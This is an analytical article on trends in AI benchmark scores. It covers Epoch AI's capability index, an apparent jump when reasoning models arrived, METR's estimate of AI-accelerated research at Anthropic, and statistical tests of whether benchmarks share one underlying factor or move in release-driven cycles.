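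Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on synthetic data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, even if the detector caught every real acceleration, an alarm would only raise the probability of one from 50% to 72%. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

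On the real scores, the detector put the break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. On the public scale these are about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, close to the later estimates from Epoch AI's longer series. The ratio of the slopes was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the detector did not flag an acceleration. The two analyses agree on the month, but this adds little evidence because they use much the same scores and the same kind of search. Epoch AI has also pointed out that a real acceleration might be gradual, in which case a method that looks for a single breakpoint is unsuitable.

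### A jump and a steeper slope

Two lines that have to meet cannot show a sudden jump. Epoch AI's September 2026 update removed that restriction by fitting one line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

Epoch AI's tables give weekly values for each line, so the jump can be separated from the change in slope. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The jump was therefore 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. Any growth in the gap after that date comes from the steeper slope.

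| Date | Reasoning line | Non-reasoning line | Gap | Part due to the jump | Part due to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 27 February 2025 | 143.8 | 135.6 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 143.7 (extended) | 18.2 | 4.7 | 13.5 |

The last row is based on the assumption that non-reasoning models would have continued on their earlier trend. Nobody can check this, because Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

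The jump may explain why the first analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning models were available. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit that forces the two lines to join must therefore put the corner between February and September, a range that includes April, even if the real change happened in one step in September.

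The non-reasoning records support a second reading, in which the pace picked up in early 2024, without reasoning models, and later rose from about 11 to 14 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. From there to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, non-reasoning records rose by about 10.8 points a year. Extending this steeper non-reasoning line to June 2026 shrinks the gap from 18 points to 11.

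The trend line is too flat if it starts with GPT-4, an exceptionally strong model, and too steep if it starts with Claude 3 Opus, which came at the end of a lull. The jump is about the same size either way (4.7 or 4.9 points), so it is much better established than the doubling of the slope.

### What might have caused it

#### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

The jump coincides with o1, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show the effect of reasoning training more clearly than the frontier models do. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days later. V3 has an ECI score of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7, so training an existing model to reason added 6.6 points, about as much as the non-reasoning frontier gained in a year. The gain was smaller on METR's tasks, where the time horizon rose from 18 to 27 minutes, just over half a doubling.

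The main objection is that scores were already rising quickly in the spring and summer of 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that did not reason at length. A reasonable answer is that developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning, especially for programming, before anyone released a model that showed long chains of thought. But this is hard to test because developers seldom disclose how they divide their training budgets.

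#### Computation spent on each answer

Reasoning models also use far more computation when they answer, and Epoch AI does not try to separate this change from the others that came with them. If an index compares a cheap 2023 model with a 2026 model run at an expensive setting, some of the gain comes from extra spending.

OpenAI's Pro versions, which work longer on each answer, show roughly how large this effect is. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro 1.8 points more than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3.0 points more than GPT-5.5. The largest lead equals only about 11 weeks of progress at the present pace. Because the leads have grown, they also make the slope slightly steeper, but flagship scores still rise by about 13 points a year without the Pro versions.

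This comparison leaves out the extra computation that the standard models themselves use, which could be the larger part and could keep growing for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

#### A cheap method that is getting expensive

A third explanation is that reinforcement learning brought a temporary gain while it was still cheap to scale up, as *METR Time Horizons* argued in forecasting slower growth for 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the extra training for R1 took less than a fifth of the model's total computation. Epoch AI put the cost of reinforcement learning at about 10% of the cost of initial training for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement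 learning would multiply the total training budget by more than five.

If that limit had already been reached in mid-2025, the frontier should have slowed within about a year, but it did not. The record rose by 13.4 points in the 329 days from o1-mini to GPT-5 (14.8 points a year) and by 12.5 points in the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (14.9 points a year). This is evidence against an early end to the gains, but they could still end later. Grok 4's developer may have been ahead of its rivals in this kind of spending, and growing computation per answer may have hidden a slowdown in training.

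#### AI that speeds up its own development

AI assistance with research cannot explain much of the change in 2024. The best models that summer had time horizons of about 20 minutes on METR's tasks, so they could complete only small pieces of a researcher's work. AI assistance is a much more plausible explanation for the period since late 2025, and METR examined it at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

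METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

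METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's own index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The earlier period begins around the time to which Epoch AI's first analysis dated the 2024 speed-up, so this is a second speed-up on top of that one.

METR's overall judgement is that the pace on well-specified tasks is "around twice" the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by a true ratio near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis in other reasonable ways. That range is wider than the published 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of method.

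When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

#### What the unreleased models add

The scores of Anthropic's public models show less acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes them as following a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above it. Anthropic estimated the change in slope several times, placing the break at a different model's release each time. The estimate depends on which model the analyst picks, for the same reason that it depends on the date when the analyst searches for one.

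Epoch AI's September table gives a similar picture. A line through Anthropic's successive best models rises by 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 it rises by 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. Without Claude Fable 5, the second slope is 14.3 points a year, only about 1.1 times the first. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from one strong model, which is too little to tell whether the line has become steeper or has only shifted up once.

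In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a one-off step could explain the results of the public models, but he thinks the internal models rule it out. The internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is less likely to reflect what they hoped to find.

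#### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen by 0.9 times the old rate, about 0.7 times the old rate would come from AI's help and 0.2 from everything else. Bot Mutiny notes that METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

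Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster individual does not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

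#### Limits of the assessment

METR lists several reasons why its figure could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the gain in general ability. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would inflate any ratio that uses it as a baseline. The figure could also soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's view changed several times during the investigation and that it has little confidence in the conclusion.

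The redactions are a more basic limit. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most.

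Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help competitors go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

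METR's finding is consistent with the steady gain of 14 points a year on the public index, because one developer can speed up for a year before its models change the slope of the frontier, especially if it does not release the best ones. Anthropic set only one of the 13 reasoning records up to June 2026, and OpenAI set ten.

### How the September projection has held up

Epoch AI extended its reasoning line beyond the last record it used, Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The interval accounts for errors in the index, using Epoch AI's refits on resampled versions of it, and for luck in individual releases, using the typical scatter of models around each line. It assumes that the trend stays straight.

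The first real test came within weeks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 166 by 16 September 2026. The line gives 165.8 for the following day. The record had risen by about 3.5 points since June, compared with the 3.9 points the line had predicted.

By 17 November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. A record exactly on the projected line in early December would be almost 3 points above GPT-6 Astra's September score. But a record still at 166 would also fall inside the projection's interval, by less than a point, so even no improvement since September would not yet have refuted it.

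Small differences from the line also mean little because the scores themselves get revised. On 4 November Epoch AI switched the index to its Bayesian method, with the same two anchor models, so scores published since then are calculated differently from those behind the September line. Even before the switch, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 in the 1 September data to 162 about two weeks later, a larger change than GPT-6 Astra's distance from the line.

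## Whether benchmarks share one underlying trend

Epoch AI's projection treats 59 benchmarks as measures of one number per model and extends a single trend line for that number. This makes sense only if the benchmarks move together for a lasting reason. Scores on nearly every benchmark have risen over time. A stronger claim is that a common factor, an unobserved quantity such as general ability, drives them all, so that progress on one test is evidence of progress on another. Rising scores alone can produce most of the statistics that people cite for this stronger claim.

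### How a shared calendar imitates a shared cause

Suppose that release date explains 60% of the variance in scores on each of two tests, and that the rest is independent noise. If every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a model's scores *x* and *y* are

$$x = \sqrt{0.6}\,d + \sqrt{0.4}\,u, \qquad y = \sqrt{0.6}\,d + \sqrt{0.4}\,v$$

where *d* is the release date and *u* and *v* are the noise. The two scores have only *d* in common, so their correlation is √0.6 × √0.6, or 0.60. There is no further link. A model that does unusually well for its date on one test is no more likely than any other to do unusually well on the other. Anything else that rose steadily over the same years, such as the number of electric cars on the road, would also correlate with both scores.

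The 60% figure is realistic. In the data Krakauer compiled, release date explains between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Release date alone would therefore give those two tests a correlation of about 0.58.

#### Principal components

Analysts usually look for a common factor with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. They put every test on the same footing, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and consider all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1. The set that gives the sum the largest variance defines the first component. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, that component's share of the total variance is

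$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If scores on five tests were uncorrelated, the first principal component would explain 20% of the variance, apart from sampling error. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.60 only because scores depend on release date, it would explain 68%. Its weights would all be positive and equal, a pattern people tend to interpret as general ability.

Unrelated series that wander without a steady direction can also appear to share a trend. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few principal components account for nearly all the variation in a large set of unrelated nonstationary series, meaning series with no fixed average to which they return. For long random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, the first component alone accounts for 6/π², or about 61%. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary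 and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) gives a milder example, with 100 independent series, only some of them nonstationary. Over 100 periods, the first three components seemed to account for 38% of the variance, compared with about a tenth for pure noise. A selection rule meant to catch the error reliably gave the correct answer of no common factors only when the series had 600 or more time points.

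#### Factor analysis

Factor analysis is a close relative of PCA that separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. For test *j*, the standardised score is

$$z_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

where *f* is the common factor, *λ* the test's loading on it, and *ε* everything that the test does not share with the others. In the calendar example each loading is 0.77, the square root of 0.6. The factor accounts for 60% of the total variance but 100% of the common variance, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

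Analysts often use Horn's parallel analysis to decide how many factors are real. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which destroys any correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. They keep a factor only if its eigenvalue (its variance, in units of one test) exceeds 95% of the eigenvalues from the shuffled data. Krakauer found a threshold of 2.06 for five tests and 19 models. The calendar example, with an eigenvalue of 3.4, would pass easily because parallel analysis detects correlation between scores but not its cause.

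### Removing what the date predicts

Detrending means fitting a line through each test's scores against release date and keeping only the residuals. A positive residual means that the model did better than expected for its date. The correlation between two tests' residuals follows from three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{xy\cdot d} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

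In the calendar example, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, so no correlation remains after detrending. If the correlation between the two tests were 0.87 instead, a correlation of about 0.68 would remain.

Detrending scores by date can remove real improvement, because newer models have better data, algorithms and training. It can also remove too little of the trend. If all scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, a straight line would miss the jump on every test, and the shared errors would look like a common factor.

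Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied the method to newer data than Krakauer's, using a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. One operator runs every test on the leaderboard with the same harness. Zhu used twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid work, and had complete scores for 96 model settings. A model tested at several levels of effort counts as several settings.

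| Data | Measure | Before | After removing the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 5 tests, 19 models | First component, share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, 4 tests, 22 models | First component, share of total variance | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, 12 tests, 96 model settings | First factor, share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, 12 tests, 89 distinct models | First factor, share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

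Krakauer's 90% is far above the 40 to 60% typical of human intelligence tests, and above the 68% that the calendar example would give. After detrending, all ten correlations among the five tests were still positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. A model that scored well for its date in competition mathematics usually also scored well for its date in science questions and programming.

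Release dates can't explain that pattern, but model size might. Developers release small, cheap models in the same months as large ones, and the large ones score higher on nearly every benchmark. Zhu cites Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis of 591 models, in which the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

Zhu reports a drop of 14.9 points with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are consistent with no change. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported that the test failed by 0.1 points, but that threshold came from a misreading of earlier work.

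The starting figure of 74.5% is sensitive to the choice of method. It assumes three factors, although parallel analysis selected one, in which case the share would be 100% by definition. It rises to 91.8% if the percentage scores are first converted to log-odds, and to 94.5% if ranks are used. Zhu also used the general factor alone to predict scores on the four work benchmarks, leaving each one out in turn. It explained only 11% of the variance, whereas a plain average of the other tests explained 77%. In these data, general ability is therefore easier to see in the average than in the factor meant to represent it.

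### Has the common factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer split the models into periods and ran PCA on four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) within each. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% for four models after that. He suggests that the share fell because developers, who had all been training larger models on more data, began to specialise.

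The last figure is almost uninformative because four models can differ in at most three independent ways. The first component therefore has to explain at least a third of the variance, and it would typically explain around 60% even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a statistical test.

The earlier decline also appears on five tests, where the share fell from 92% to 77% with seven models in each period. Those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.99, and one of 0.71 has an interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. The sample is therefore too small to establish the fall, which Krakauer treats as real. Saturation could also explain it. As models approach the ceiling of MMLU or GSM8K, their scores bunch together, noise makes up more of the remaining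 differences, and correlations with other tests shrink.

Two other results make a collapse unlikely. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on four tests stayed above 90%. Zhu's data from July 2026 contain many later reasoning models and twelve more varied tests, and the first component still explains 79% of the variance.

Krakauer's evidence that skills trade off against one another is partly an artifact of his method. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But subtracting a component that weights *K* tests equally pushes the remaining correlations towards an average of −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, even if no skill trades off against another.

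The groups of tests are better evidence because they also appear in the detrended scores, which this arithmetic does not affect. In those scores, the correlation is 0.90 between GSM8K and HumanEval and 0.86 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, but only 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Routine execution and hard reasoning therefore seem to be partly separate.

### One factor, or one factor and several smaller ones

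*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible structures, each specifying which abilities affect which questions, and therefore how strongly the answers to any two questions should correlate. It uses individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on six benchmarks. The table shows how far the predicted correlations are from the real ones (lower is better) and how well each structure separates right from wrong answers on data it was not fitted to (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

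| Structure | Misfit | Accuracy on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability acting through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Separate abilities that correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

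The structure with unrelated abilities predicts answers well but cannot account for the correlations between benchmarks. The two structures with freely correlated abilities match the correlations but predict answers much worse, which suggests that they fit noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the structure that combines a general ability with unrelated benchmark abilities. It predicts answers well and matches the correlations. The structure with a single ability does somewhat worse on both.

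When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark abilities partly reflect leftover correlation that cuts across benchmarks. General ability rises strongly with model size. The ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, hardly depends on size but does depend on how developers tune a model after its main training. If model size grows and tuning improves at different speeds, the benchmarks that rely on them will follow different trends.

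The sample limits how well this result generalizes to frontier models. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, and none are closed models from the leading companies.

The number of further factors analysts find depends a good deal on their rules for counting them. Zhu cites a study of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that their table of scores is effectively of rank 2, so two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce most of it.

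Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component in a PCA of the data behind the ECI explains about half the variance. This is much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because Epoch AI left out benchmarks created before 2023 and included more kinds of task, such as operating a computer and interpreting video. In a separate comparison of benchmark pairs, the median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span many years.

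The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at long tasks with tools and poorly at vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is what the title refers to.

### Cointegration

None of these analyses quite tests whether benchmarks share a trend. Detrending removes the trends, so a common factor that remains afterward shows that models with high scores for their release date on one benchmark tend to have high scores for their date on others. The trends themselves could still have separate causes.

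Economists have a stricter test. Two nonstationary series are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary, so that they can wander anywhere but never drift permanently apart. The single-index equation behind the ECI implies exactly this. If a model's ability is *C*, and benchmarks 1 and 2 have slopes *α* and difficulties *D*, the log-odds *L* of the two scores satisfy

$$L_1 = \alpha_1(C-D_1), \quad L_2 = \alpha_2(C-D_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{L_1}{\alpha_1} - \frac{L_2}{\alpha_2} = D_2 - D_1$$

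The right side is constant. Noise can push the difference on the left away from that constant only temporarily. If the difference keeps growing, the two benchmarks do not depend on one ability in the way the equation assumes.

The usual test has two steps, which *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) applies to counts of patents. The analyst first fits a line from one series to the other:

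$$Y_t = a + bX_t + e_t$$

The analyst then checks whether the residuals return to zero, by regressing each change in the residual on its previous value:

$$e_t - e_{t-1} = \gamma e_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

A clearly negative *γ* means that gaps tend to close. If *γ* is near zero, gaps don't tend to close, and the apparent link between the series may be spurious. The threshold for *γ* is stricter than in an ordinary regression, because fitting the line already makes the residuals as small as possible.

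With more than two series, the number of separate trends equals the number of series minus the number of independent stationary combinations, as *Price Discovery in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2025) explains. A single trend behind all 59 benchmarks in the ECI would therefore require 58 such combinations. Cointegration also matters for PCA, which suits variables that are either stationary or cointegrated, according to *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (2024).

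Checking the residuals of a PCA for trends is no substitute for testing whether the benchmarks share a trend. Onatski and Wang found that standard tests on these residuals often wrongly suggest that a few factors account for most of the drift.

#### Why the test is hard to run on benchmarks

Krakauer, Zhu, and Hardy and colleagues do not test for cointegration, and the public data would make it difficult.

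- Few benchmarks have enough models in common. Only four of Krakauer's 39 models have a score on IFEval. When Ho and colleagues compared 38 benchmarks with METR's time horizons, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data.
- The series are short. With 20 observations, the test statistic has to be below about −3.7. If gaps between two benchmarks really did shrink by half at every new observation, the statistic would typically be around −3, so the test would usually miss the link.
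- Scores saturate, so the gap between an easy test and a harder one can widen even if one ability drives both. Log-odds correct for this in principle but magnify small errors near the top.
- Release dates are uneven, and the records on two tests often belong to different models.

If two series both rise in straight lines, apart from temporary noise, some weighted difference between them is always flat, whatever causes the two rises. Test scores and the number of electric cars would pass a test for a shared trend if both rose this way. The analyst therefore has to add a time trend to the regression, which leaves only lasting departures from the two straight lines as evidence. For example, an acceleration that appears on every benchmark would count in favour of a shared trend. Epoch AI's April comparison found an acceleration on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, whose record is short.

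### What a single index predicts and what it hides

The practical case for a single index is that it predicts benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their index implies with the real ones and found an average *R*² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They had used these scores to fit the index, so the comparison is lenient. Their index also correlated more closely with METR's time horizons (*R*² = 0.85) than most single benchmarks did, including GPQA Diamond (0.75).

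Zhu's test is stricter because the predictor is built without the benchmark it has to predict. It also shows how much of the predictor's success is due to the passage of time. The table gives the variance explained on the four work benchmarks.

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

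Dates and scale alone predict almost half of the variance, and the average adds 31 points, so the tests have more in common than their dates. Using three numbers instead of one adds only 4 points. That improvement was statistically clear with linear methods and also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, but it reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted worse overall. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes models, but that the separate scores still add information.

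Other methods for filling in missing scores, like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, use more than one number per model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out that such methods use only total scores and ignore the answers to individual questions, which might reveal narrower skills.

#### Specialisation

The main objection to a single index is that it hides what models are good at. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. In Ho and colleagues' data, the index underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026)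 found the programming advantage in most generations of Claude, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Differences of this size barely affect the 36-point rise since GPT-4, but they can change which model ranks first. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by general ability, after adjusting for who had submitted them and how they had been tuned. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place.

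The choice of index can also change a conclusion. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, repeated its tests with a ranking based on people's preferences and with the Artificial Analysis index. All three of its findings held on the preference ranking, but only two held on the Artificial Analysis index.

#### Why separate indices for each field don't settle it

Epoch AI scales its indices for mathematics and software engineering to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so comparing them can't directly test whether fields follow separate trends. The indices can still show a sudden jump in one field, or a company's models moving from below average to above average in it.

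A model with a single trend can fit benchmark scores well even if abilities in different fields improve separately, because it fits a slope for each test. Suppose that general ability rises by 10 points a year, while mathematical ability, measured on its own scale, rises by 20. Scores on mathematics tests would climb twice as fast, and the model would fit steeper slopes to those tests. A single trend of 10 points a year would then predict the real scores well, with the faster growth in mathematics absorbed into the slopes. A good fit therefore shows that the fields have kept a stable relation to one another, but it is little evidence that they have the same cause.

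Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because customers want them all and developers work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters when the trends stop being steady. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though they might spend as much if skills carried over well between fields.

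Epoch AI suggests trying models on an unusual test that nobody has trained them for and checking whether the general index predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they cannot be sure that a test is unusual for the models. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which would bias the comparison. If the common trend exists because developers improve every ability separately, it could continue for years, but only while they can afford to keep doing so.

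## Whether scores move in cycles set by model releases

Even if all benchmarks share one trend, the best score doesn't follow it smoothly. It stays the same for weeks and then jumps when a new model comes out, a pattern that can easily be mistaken for a cycle. Similarly, a child who grows steadily but is measured only on birthdays appears to grow in yearly jumps. Measuring every month would make the jumps smaller and more frequent, but the child would grow no faster. In a cycle, the child would repeatedly grow quickly for some months and slowly for others.

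### The staircase in Epoch AI's data

The September 2026 table from Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models. The first and last came out 635 days apart, so a new record came about every 53 days, and each record beat the previous one by an average of 2.2 points. The last column shows how far each score was from the fitted straight line on the model's release day.

| Model | Days since last record | Step (points) | Distance from the line |
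|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | – | – | −0.7 |
| o1 | 96 | 6.0 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 104 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 55 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | +1.6 |
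| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

Suppose ability rose exactly along the trend line, a new record came every 53 days, and every score measured ability without error. The record would be on the line on each release day, fall 2.1 points behind over the next 53 days, and then jump back. The gap between the record and the line would follow a sawtooth pattern with a period of 53 days, even though ability had no cycle.

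The real sawtooth is less even. The record was 4.4 points below the line on the day before o1 came out and 3.7 points below on the day before Gemini 3 Pro. The record crosses the line only 11 times in 636 days. It would cross about 210 times if each day's position were independent of the day before, but a record stands until another model beats it. An analyst who treated every day as a separate observation would therefore find overwhelming evidence of waves.

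OpenAI's release schedule produced what looked like a short cycle in scores. From o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, large and small steps in scores alternate (2.4, 0.5, 2.5, 0.3, 2.8). Both small steps come from OpenAI's Pro versions, which Epoch AI dates about two months after the standard models. From GPT-5.2 onwards, the Pro and standard versions have the same release date, and the alternation disappears.

The release schedule also changes over time. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic improved on its own best score 11 times. The first five improvements took an average of 105 days each, and the last six took 51. A cycle that followed Anthropic's releases would have roughly doubled in speed over that period.

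Comparing only two models can also suggest a slump or a boom that isn't there. The record rose by 9.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 Pro, and by 21 points a year between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, but all three scores lie within 2.2 points of the same straight line. GPT-5 Pro is the furthest below it, so progress looks slow before that model and fast after it.

### A model with a trend, a cycle and noise

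Economists have a standard way to separate a cycle from a trend, called an unobserved-components model. It treats each score *y* as a sum of three parts that nobody can see separately:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \psi_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *μ* is the trend, *ψ* the cycle and *ε* the noise on day *t*. The trend has a slope, *β*, which can itself change:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \beta_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

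The terms *η* and *ζ* are random shocks that average zero. If both are always zero, the trend is a straight line. Shocks to the slope let the trend bend gradually, so the model can fit a lasting acceleration as a rise in *β* rather than as the upswing of a cycle.

The cycle is easiest to picture as a point that moves around a circle by an angle *ω* every day:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\psi_t\\ \psi^*_t\end{pmatrix} = \rho \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega & \sin\omega\\ -\sin\omega & \cos\omega\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\psi_{t-1}\\ \psi^*_{t-1}\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\kappa_t\\ \kappa^*_t\end{pmatrix}$$

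The first coordinate, *ψ*, is the cycle's effect on the score. The second, *ψ*\*, is needed only to determine whether the cycle is rising or falling. A full turn takes 2π/*ω* days. The damping factor *ρ*, between 0 and 1, shrinks the circle a little each day, and the shocks *κ* keep it from vanishing.

Suppose the period is 180 days and *ρ* is 0.995, and the cycle is at a peak 2 points above the trend. The expected departure from the trend is then −1.3 points after 90 days and +0.8 after 180. If the 2 points were noise, the expected departure would be zero on both dates. A test for cycles therefore has to check whether past departures partly predict future ones.

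#### How the Kalman filter handles irregular dates

The Kalman filter estimates the hidden parts one score at a time. It predicts the next score, compares the prediction with the score that arrives, and moves its estimate part of the way towards it. If *P* is the variance of the prediction (its squared standard deviation) and *R* the variance of the measurement error, the filter closes this share of the gap:

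$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

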